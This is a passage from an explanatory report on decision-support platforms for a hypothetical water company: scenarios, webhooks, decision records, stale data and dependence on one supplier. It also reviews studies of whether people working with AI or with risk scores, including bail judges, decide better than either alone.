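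The screen can also mislead. Palantir's *Temporary scenarios* shows that a developer has to set a table to load its data from the scenario. If the developer forgets, the table shows live data, and the head of maintenance may conclude that moving the crews makes no difference.

Workday's *concept personal scenarios* describes a similar arrangement for financial planning. A new scenario starts with the same data as the base version, and colleagues can approve, return or discard changes before anyone merges them. As with Onyx's simulation, a scenario can't show effects that its models leave out, such as the extra travel time from a remote depot.

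### Sending the decision to the system that carries it out

When the planner approves an inspection, the platform has to create a work order in the maintenance system. Palantir can do this with a webhook, a request that one program sends to another over a network. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two ways to set up the webhook, which fail differently.

In the first, the platform sends the request before it changes its own data. If the maintenance system rejects the work order, the platform changes nothing and shows the planner an error. But if the request succeeds and the platform's own update then fails, a crew has a work order for a pump that still appears unscheduled, and the planner may order the inspection again.

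In the second arrangement, the platform updates its own data first and sends the request afterwards. The planner may see a success message before the request has gone out. If the request then fails, the platform doesn't show the planner the failure, so the pump appears on the schedule but no crew arrives. An action can include several requests sent after the update but only one sent before it. If a plan must update five systems through webhooks, the platform therefore can't wait for all five to confirm before it changes its own data.

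Programmers can similarly mistake a processed request for a successful action. According to the notes in Palantir's software development kit, status code 200, which usually indicates success on the web, means only that the server received and processed the request. The program has to read the validation result to find out whether the action took effect.

The water company can give every work order a unique number and have the maintenance system reject duplicates. It can also compare the two systems every night and list any inspections that appear in only one. Palantir (2025) offers an alert based on the number of failed actions in a period, which would help staff notice a wider fault.

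The last step is to return outcome data to the platform. The crew's findings and any later failure should carry the number of the original decision, because a pump may have several inspections in a year. The company also needs outcomes for the pumps it did not inspect, so that it can compare them with the inspected ones.

### Building the same chain around a rules engine

The water company could assemble a similar system from open parts. It would keep the joined data in an ordinary database, save the forecast in a standard exchange format and put the inspection rule in a DMN table. An open-source engine, such as Apache KIE's, would run the table. The company would still have to build the planner's screen, the decision record and the connection to the maintenance system, because DMN covers only the decision logic.

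To test a change in this design, a program sends the engine a different inspection cost and compares the new recommendations with the old ones, without changing any live data. A schedule for the whole fleet also needs an optimiser. FICO's product treats each set of inputs as a separate scenario, and FICO's *Scenario resources* lists commands for creating or cloning a scenario, changing its data and reading its run log.

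Open-source software can resemble Palantir's design more closely. diocrafts' *action types* documents a small project in which actions update objects, create links, run functions and call webhooks. However, other suppliers have not agreed to support the project's format as a standard.

A rules engine is probably enough for a single decision with a dozen inputs. A full platform makes more sense when many decisions depend on data about the same pumps, crews and costs, since the company would otherwise have to build and maintain connections to that data for each decision.

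### Using a language model to ask questions

A language model can let staff query the system in ordinary language. Palantir (2026) offers an interface for this, AIP Analyst, whose settings control which data and tools it can use. Suppose the planner asks, "Which hospital pumps would drop off the list if an inspection cost £500?" The language model selects the objects to retrieve, then calls the function that holds the inspection rule and enters the new cost. The function raises the threshold for these pumps from 1.25% to about 1.6% and returns the ones that no longer pass, and the language model writes the answer.

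The function should do the calculation even if the language model is good at arithmetic. A deterministic function gives the same output for the same inputs, so the company can test it in advance and rerun it during an investigation. A language model may word its reasoning differently each time or leave out a term, such as the share of failures that inspections prevent. The function also keeps the chatbot consistent with the planner's list, because both use the same version of the rule.

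A language model can use a tool and still give a wrong answer. If it interprets "hospital pumps" as pumps on Hospital Road, the function will do an exact calculation on the wrong pumps. The answer should therefore show the filters and input values used. Palantir's *AIP architecture* says that developers can trace the steps in a workflow and switch between language models from different suppliers. After a switch, the company should repeat its tests, because the new model may choose different tools for the same question.

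Whether a conversation helps people decide is a separate question. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard among 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used one of the two for three tasks based on the same simulated year of factory data. The chatbot used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with functions that could retrieve but not change machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required managers to combine more information. The table shows the averages estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

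| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Second | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Third | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the first task, but the time differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance. So could the difference in overall accuracy, which was 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard. In the main analysis, the chatbot had a reliable lead in accuracy on the first task, but a supplementary analysis found no reliable difference on any single task. Managers reported less mental effort with the chatbot, although the gap more than halved between the first task and the third.

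The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its output with another analytical tool. This was a stated intention, and the experiment did not measure whether they would follow correct answers and reject wrong ones.

Every manager did the tasks in the same order, so the chatbot's advantage may have shrunk partly because dashboard users were getting more practice. The harder tasks had no single correct answer, so accuracy meant agreement with the researchers' scoring rules. The 29 of 64 chatbot users who pasted in the task's wording were about 59 seconds faster on average, but a planner at work rarely has a ready-written question to paste. One author holds a senior position at Zerynth, which provided access to GPT-4o and whose analytics product influenced the dashboard's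 design.

A newer language model might do better on the third task. But Figliè and colleagues suggest that the task is hard partly because users must remember and compare figures across successive answers, whereas a dashboard shows them all together. They recommend combining a chatbot with a dashboard. At the water company, the chatbot could answer the question about hospital pumps and open the relevant list beside its answer.

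### What a decision record should contain

The decision record is the stored account of one decision, from the data behind it to the outcome. Palantir's *Action log* describes a feature that stores part of this account. The table compares an invented record for one pump with the values that Palantir lists for the log.

| Field | Water company's entry | Palantir's action log |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Pump 118 | Identifier of each object changed |
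| Person and time | Planner 7, 3 March, 09:14 | User and time of the action |
| Decision logic | Inspection rule, version 12 | Version of the action type |
| Input values | Vibration 4.1 mm/s, measured 28 February, received 1 March | Optional |
| Data version | Snapshot from 3 March, 02:00 | Not listed |
| Prediction | 5.8% | Optional |
| Predictive model | Version 3 | Not listed |
| Costs and effect | Inspection £400, failure £8,000, 80% prevented | Optional |
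| Recommendation | Leave alone, because inspecting would lose £29 on average | Optional |
| Choice and reason | Leave alone, agrees with recommendation | Optional |
| Action sent and reply | None | Identifiers of any webhooks, but no reply listed |
| Outcome | Failed on 20 March | Not listed |

Most of the optional entries depend on how the company designs the action. The log can store an action's parameters, the values that a person or program supplies when submitting it, so the company could include the model version, data version and reason as parameters. It should add these and turn on the log before launch, because turning on the log later doesn't create records for earlier actions.

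Palantir's log may not record the choice to leave pump 118 alone, because it includes only actions that succeed and a planner who leaves a pump alone may not submit one. The log would then show the inspections the planner approved but not the recommendations they rejected. The planner's company needs an action that records the choice itself, including the choice to do nothing.

If a language model helped with the decision, the record should also include the model's version, the question, the tools it called, their results and the answer the planner saw. Asking the same question again may produce different wording or a different sequence of tool calls.

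### Why today's data cannot explain last month's decision

After pump 118 fails, an investigator wants to know why nobody inspected it. The maintenance system now contains a vibration reading taken on 2 March that didn't arrive until 5 March, two days after the decision. The analysts have also replaced forecast version 3 with version 4. The investigator could get any of four answers from the platform, depending on which reading and which forecast version they use.

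| | Reading available on 3 March | Reading that arrived on 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast version 3 | 5.8%, leave alone | 8.0%, inspect |
| Forecast version 4 | 7.1%, inspect | 10.5%, inspect |

Only the top-left figure matches what the planner saw. If the company has kept only its current data and model, the platform will show 10.5%, and the planner will seem to have ignored a risk well above the 6.25% threshold. The original record points to a different problem, the three-day delay in receiving the reading. To reconstruct the decision, the company needs to know when each reading was taken and when it arrived. A search for readings taken before 3 March would wrongly include the late one.

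An identifier for pump 118 doesn't preserve what the pump's page showed that morning. Where Palantir's log lists an edited object, it can't store the object's other properties, although the company can capture some of them through parameters. *Object Changes*, from the documentation of the open-source network inventory tool NetBox, describes a fuller record, with copies of the object before and after each edit. Even these copies would not explain the recommendation unless the company also kept the forecast and the rule.

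Palantir claims to store the data version with each decision, but the action log's listed fields don't include it. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for a demonstration, for example by reproducing the recommendation for a decision made three months ago, even though the data and model have since changed.

### Stale data, wrong matches and missing inputs

Stale data often looks normal on the screen. Suppose a planner marks a pump as out of service, and a month later the asset register lists it as running again. Palantir's *How user edits are applied* explains that, by default, a person's edit to a property takes priority over later updates from the source. The platform will still show the pump as out of service, and the inspection list may leave it out indefinitely. The company using the platform can instead apply the most recent value, but this requires a reliable timestamp from the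 source. If the timestamp is blank, the person's edit still takes priority.

Data can also change while someone is deciding. Palantir warns that the version of an object shown in a user's form may differ from the version the server loads when the user submits the form. The planner might approve an inspection based on a predicted risk of 10% just as a new reading lowers it to 4%. The application should send the displayed risk with the approval, so that the server can prompt the planner to look again if the risk has changed and the record can show what they saw.

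Mismatched identities attach the right data to the wrong thing. A pump might be listed as "0118" in the sensor system and "P-118" in the maintenance system. If the pipeline fails to match them, the pump appears to have no vibration history. A false match is harder to spot, and can happen when the company gives a replacement pump the old pump's number. Palantir identifies each object by its primary key, a value unique to that record. If a deleted source row returns with the same key, earlier edits apply to it again, so the new pump could inherit the old pump's out-of-service mark. The company should never reuse pump numbers, and it should count unmatched and duplicate records after every pipeline run.

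Some inputs exist in historical data but are not available when the planner decides. For example, analysts might train the forecast on each month's average vibration, but if the planner chooses inspections on the third of the month, most of that month's readings don't exist yet. The forecast will look accurate on past data and perform worse after launch. To prevent this, the analysts should rebuild each training example from the readings that had arrived by the decision date, which is another reason to store arrival times.

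### Depending on one supplier

The more of this chain a company builds in one product, the harder it is to leave. A table of pumps is fairly easy to export, but the links, functions, actions, permissions and scenarios are harder to move because they run on the supplier's own software. Palantir describes its ontology as a language, an engine and a set of developer tools, made up of dozens of components. Palantir also offers a choice of language models, but that doesn't make these other parts portable.

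Dependence can become apparent when the supplier changes its product. In its documentation, Palantir told customers to move from its older object storage to the newer version and gave 30 June 2026 as the older one's last day. The older storage rejected an edit if any object version it was tracking had changed before the edit was applied. The newer one checks fewer objects, which causes fewer interruptions but gives weaker protection against acting on outdated information. A customer whose safeguards relied on the old checks would have to add its own.

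Open standards reduce this dependence but don't remove it. Another engine can run the water company's DMN table if it supports the same version and features, but the table is only one part of the system. The company can keep the inspection rule and trained forecast in standard formats, and regularly export its decision records to storage it controls. Before signing a contract, it could try to run one exported decision outside the supplier's platform to see how much it would have to rebuild if it left.

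## Whether a person and a model together decide better than either alone

A platform can connect its data, models and actions correctly and still produce worse decisions than its model would have made alone. The result depends on what the person adds, which researchers measure in two ways. Augmentation means a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means the pair performs better than either alone.

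Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When they classified images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, against 73% for the AI alone. Both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. A company that compared assisted staff only with unassisted staff would count both as successes, and would not learn that the AI was better at spotting fake reviews without the staff.

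### The average result across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The experiments measured accuracy, speed, quality and other outcomes, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (difference between the two average scores ÷ standard deviation of individual scores) × small-sample correction.

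Suppose planners average 70 points on a test without AI and 75.3 with it, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The difference is 0.53 standard deviations. If each group has only ten people, the small-sample correction lowers this by about 4%, to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that about 70% of the assisted planners beat the average unassisted one. It doesn't mean 53% fewer errors, and the same *g* could represent five points on one test and one point on another.

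On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61), which is augmentation. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18), so there was no synergy. The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20, which is still reliably below zero.

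The better of the person and the model alone is a demanding benchmark, since an organisation may not know beforehand which one that is. The average is also a poor forecast for any particular platform, because more than 90% of the variation in both sets of results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

Augmentation and synergy were both higher in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Augmentation was also higher when the AI explained its output, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain in synergy. These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers examined each feature of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so an apparent benefit of dividing the work could come from something else those experiments had in common.

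The findings also apply only indirectly to many decision-support platforms. The researchers excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so an experiment with the water company's failure forecast might not have qualified. AI agents built on OpenAI models screened the papers and extracted the numbers. An auditing agent built on a Claude model, made by Anthropic, agreed with 90% of sampled screening decisions and 83% of sampled inclusion decisions. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

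Their 2024 study, which people assembled by hand, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found *g* = 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two collections barely overlap, so their agreement in direction is informative. The fall in synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments differ.

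The 2024 study also found that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. The pair beat both by *g* = 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests this is because a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a platform's reviewer does.

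Most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Where the AI gave explanations, synergy was 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes and could be due to chance. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Still, the result gives a platform's owner a reason to show reviewers how their past decisions turned out.

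### How many overrides have to be right

Suppose the water company wants to know which of 1,000 pumps have a damaged bearing. An AI model judges each pump from its vibration recordings and is right about 900 of them. An engineer working alone is right about 800. The company shows the engineer the AI's answer and lets her make the final decision. The table compares two engineers who each override the AI 80 times.

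| | Overrides that correct the AI | Overrides that spoil a right answer | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 900 |
| Engineer A with AI | 30 | 50 | 880 |
| Engineer B with AI | 50 | 30 | 920 |

Both engineers do much better than the 800 they would have managed alone, but only B improves on the AI. The general formula is

right final answers = AI's right answers + corrections − spoiled answers.

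A person and an AI together decide better than the AI alone only if the person's overrides fix more answers than they spoil. If there are only two possible answers, more than half of the overrides must be right. This threshold doesn't hold for three or more answers, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another. The comparison assumes that the final choice differs from the AI's only through overrides and that all errors are equally serious.

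Overrides raise the number of correct decisions only if more than half of them are right, which is hard when the AI is usually right. The AI here is wrong in one case out of ten, so an engineer who overrode it at random would be right 10% of the time. Engineer A is right in 30 of her 80 overrides, or 37.5%, which is far better than chance but still lowers the total.

The AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so an engineer's overrides improve the results only if the engineer is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Engineer A overrides 30% of the wrong answers and 5.6% of the right ones, a ratio of 5.4, while engineer B overrides 50% and 3.3%, a ratio of 15. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95%, the ratio would have to exceed 19, and at 98% it would have to exceed 49. Improving the AI therefore raises the standard for its reviewer, and engineer B,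 with the same skill as before, would no longer meet it at 95%.

When people override an AI, they are often wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. On average, the AI was right and the person was at first wrong in 21% of cases, and people kept their wrong answer in 66% of them. The AI was wrong and the person was at first right in 13% of cases, and people kept their right answer in 80% of them. Per 1,000 cases, that makes about 104 correct overrides and 139 incorrect ones, so only 43% of overrides were correct.

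A person working with a language model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning a 2023 OpenAI model, whose first answers were right 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually right and would have scored higher by copying its first answers.

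### Eight patterns of reliance

Counting overrides doesn't show what the person would have decided without the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) adds this by recording whether the person's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were each right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight possible patterns. The last two columns show how often each pattern occurred when radiologists read knee MRI scans and when endoscopists assessed videos of colorectal lesions.

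| Person, AI, final | Name of the pattern | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Detrimental reliance | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 | 173 |
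| 111 | Beneficial reliance | 947 | 6,464 |

Synergy requires the final decisions to beat both the AI and the person. The cases that all parties got right cancel out of these comparisons, as do other cases where the final decision was no better or worse than the one it is compared with. This leaves two conditions:

- to beat the AI, 101 + 001 must exceed 010 + 110;
- to beat the person, 011 + 001 must exceed 100 + 110.

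The conditions are simpler if the person never departs from an answer that she and the AI share, because patterns 001 and 110 then disappear. The pair needs more 101s than 010s, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction, and more 011s than 100s, which they call algorithmic correction. If the AI alone is stronger than the person alone, human correction is enough, since a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. Human correction is the same condition as more than half of the person's overrides being right.

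The researchers applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions. Clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then made a final decision. The override figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 | No |
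| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 | No |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 | No |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 | Yes |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 | Yes |

Clinicians did better with AI than without it in all seven tasks. Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone only in the three tasks where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, although on the X-rays their lead was about one percentage point.

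Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap" and argue that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. The counts support the pattern but not this explanation, because the radiologists lost accuracy by trusting themselves too much. When they were right about a knee and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis in 202 of 223 cases (91%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its diagnosis in only 46 of 284 cases (16%).

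The other three failures look similar. On bleeding risk, for example, clinicians rejected the AI's right answer in favour of their own wrong one 649 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 75 times. By contrast, the endoscopists who assessed colorectal lesions accepted 77% of the AI's right answers when their own were wrong. The trap could therefore arise even when people don't defer too much to the AI. A stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements, so people who stick to their own judgement as firmly as before will reject more right answers.

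Asking for a diagnosis first may also have made clinicians less inclined to defer than on a platform that shows its recommendation immediately. The seven tasks were not a controlled test of the trap, and five used a simulated AI. In the two that used a real one, spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

A person and an AI can decide better together than either alone, even when the AI is better than the person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the review of court rulings made when a defendant fails to respond. Unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement they checked, but people using the AI generally did better than either alone. They followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

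### When some errors cost more than others

So far, every wrong answer has counted the same. Suppose instead that missing a damaged bearing costs the water company £6,000, while opening a sound pump costs £400. The AI's 100 errors are 20 missed bearings and 80 needless jobs.

Engineer A overrides the AI correctly 30 times, catching damage it missed in 10 cases and canceling needless jobs in the other 20. In all 50 of her wrong overrides, she sends a crew to an undamaged pump. Engineer B overrides the AI correctly 50 times, canceling a needless job each time. In his 30 wrong overrides, he dismisses real damage five times and sends a crew to an undamaged pump 25 times.

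| | Right answers | Damaged pumps missed | Sound pumps opened | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 20 | 80 | £152,000 |
| Engineer A with AI | 880 | 10 | 110 | £104,000 |
| Engineer B with AI | 920 | 25 | 55 | £172,000 |

The ranking reverses. Engineer A lowers accuracy but saves £48,000, while engineer B raises accuracy and costs the company an extra £20,000.

The break-even point now depends on the direction of the override. Changing "sound" to "damaged" gains £6,000 if the engineer is right and loses £400 if she is wrong, so it pays if she is right more than 6.25% of the time. Changing "damaged" to "sound" gains £400 or loses £6,000, so it pays only if she is right more than 93.75% of the time. A platform that reports one success rate for both kinds of override would hide this difference.

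However, engineer A's saving doesn't prove that the company needs her, because the AI may have been set to make as few errors as possible, regardless of their cost. If the company lowered the probability at which the AI calls a pump damaged, the AI might catch the same ten bearings by itself. A fair comparison would set engineer A against an AI that already accounts for the cost of each kind of error.

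### Whether the person should step back

If the AI is more accurate and its reviewer cannot improve on it, the simplest way to get better decisions is to remove the reviewer. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why, leaving aside law and ethics, people should be involved at all when they could improve their results just by following the AI every time.

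*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument with a theoretical model. In the model, the value of AI advice to a person is what it adds to their own information, minus the harm from using it badly. The paper focuses on one kind of misuse, where people treat the advice as independent evidence even though it draws on facts they have already considered.

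Suppose 10% of pumps are damaged, and a certain vibration pattern is nine times as common in damaged pumps as in undamaged ones. A pump with that pattern has a 50% chance of being damaged. If an engineer notices the pattern, then sees an AI warning based on the same pattern and counts the warning as new evidence, she will put the chance at 90%.

The best arrangement in the model depends on how much the two sources of information overlap:

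- With little overlap, the person benefits from even a weak AI, and the pair does best until the AI becomes strong enough to decide alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one helps, and a very strong one should decide alone.
- With high overlap, the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over, and the pair is never the best choice.

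In all three cases, the AI eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows from the model's assumptions, not from an observed trend, but it fits the losses in experiments where the AI was stronger.

Average accuracy can hide rare but serious errors, which is one reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including in radiology or bail decisions, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided that the person reduces the number of very harmful mistakes. A reviewer does not meet this condition merely by feeling more careful, but Engineer A would meet it if a better-calibrated AI could not match her savings.

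A person can also contribute information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example is a formula that correctly predicts a man's regular trips to the cinema but has no data on the leg he has just broken. At the water company, an engineer might know that a contractor hit a pump yesterday. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), citing work by Rastogi and colleagues, explains that nobody should assume a person and a model complement each other without identifying the source of the benefit, such as different information or different objectives. If the engineer sees only the recordings that the AI has already analysed, the company will struggle to identify such a source.

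Accountability can justify leaving a decision to a person even when accuracy suffers because, unlike software, a person can answer for the decision in law and to those it affects. But if the company keeps engineer A in the process for this reason, it should know that it is accepting 20 extra errors. It might be able to preserve accountability with fewer errors, for example by making a named manager answerable for the rule and its results without requiring her to approve every case.

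Another option, besides AI advice and full automation, is to have a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues tested this procedure on ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

In the bearings example, suppose everyone's errors are independent. The AI and the first engineer would both be right in 720 cases and disagree in 260. A second engineer who is right 80% of the time would settle 208 of those correctly, bringing the total to 928, compared with 900 for the AI alone. The gain depends heavily on that independence. In the real datasets, people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. The procedure needed a second person in 22%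 to 49% of cases. The researchers calculated these results from existing judgements and did not test the procedure in a workplace.

An organisation can find out which arrangement suits a particular decision by running randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro recommends this in MIT Sloan's article because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. The water company would need to score all three on the cost of their errors as well as on accuracy, and include enough damaged pumps for the expensive mistakes to show up.

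## How professionals act on recommendations at work

Most experiments on reliance use volunteers who are new to the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. People at work, by contrast, know things that aren't on the screen, have other cases waiting, and may have to answer for a mistake.

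American bail judges and child-protection workers provide some of the most detailed evidence on how professionals respond to recommendations, because their agencies record both the software's score and the decision. The results vary widely. In one city, most judges made worse choices than the algorithm when they overrode it. Social workers in a Colorado county protected children better after they gained access to a score, even though their decisions didn't match it any more closely.

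### Bail judges who override a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The system recommended detaining anyone with the top score for a new arrest and releasing everyone else. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

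The professionals overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Recommendations to detain were made in only about 16% of cases but accounted for nearly half of the overrides.

A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she accepts its ranking of defendants but wants to release more or fewer of them. Only the first kind of override tests her skill at prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a new offence. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to 12 such cases, the judge's choices led to two more cases with the same number of people released.

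This comparison is missing some data, because the algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the court's assignment of cases, which was effectively random among judges on the same shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the later behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group behaves. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone in the group.

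On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. About 10% of the judges, working with the software, did better than it would have done alone.

These results assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. That is reasonable here, because the law required them to consider only this risk. It would be a poor assumption for sentencing, where a judge may also weigh punishment. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

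The estimates also describe the judges as a group better than they describe any one judge. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, but most individual estimates were still too imprecise to show reliably who was skilled. A company that wants to give its best reviewers more freedom would have the same difficulty identifying them, and would probably have fewer cases per reviewer.

### Two trials that hid the score from judges

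Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, which compares judges with an algorithm, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, can show how judges would have decided without one. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history in dozens of American jurisdictions. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first known one of its kind with judges and risk scores.

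Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of them. The software also calculated a recommendation for the other half, but the judge did not see it.

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail against a recommendation for a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
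| Judge gave a signature bond against a recommendation for cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| All departures from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge did not see it, so most of the agreement when the judge did see it was probably not deference. Displaying the recommendation raised agreement by only about six percentage points. It did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy, which the researchers defined as setting cash bail for people who would otherwise miss court or offend and not for others. A large improvement was unlikely because, if the PSA only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed only about six decisions in 100.

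Replacing the judge with the PSA would probably have led to worse decisions. On missed court dates and violent crime, the PSA alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It tended to recommend cash bail too often for people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

This study and the mid-Atlantic one set different tests, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the PSA's recommendations as they stood, so a strict cut-off counted against the tool even if it ranked defendants well. The Wisconsin trial also covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*. That judge might have been as skilled as the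 top 10% in the mid-Atlantic city.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. It covers 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. Utah's judges make this decision from a file, without a hearing. They see the charges, a short sworn statement from the police, any criminal history they choose to look up and, in a randomly chosen group of cases, the PSA.

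The Utah judges were much stricter than the PSA recommended. They set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when the PSA was hidden and 46.1% when it was shown. Including cases where they released someone against the recommendation, they departed from it in about 58% and 52% of cases, respectively. The Wisconsin judge mostly departed from the PSA to be more lenient. The scores work the same way in both places, but each area has its own formula for turning them into a recommendation, and the judges have their own standards.

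We can't tell from rearrest figures whether the Utah judges were right to be strict. When judges couldn't see the PSA, 14.0% of the people they gave cash bail although the PSA recommended release had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those they released as the PSA recommended. The judges may have noticed risks that the score didn't reflect. But some people who couldn't pay stayed in jail, where they had no chance to reoffend, and nobody knows how the group would have behaved if released without cash bail.

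The modest influence of the scores in both trials contrasts with earlier predictions. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm making release decisions alone and estimated in 2018 that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The review also describes a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in both jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

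### Child-protection teams in Colorado

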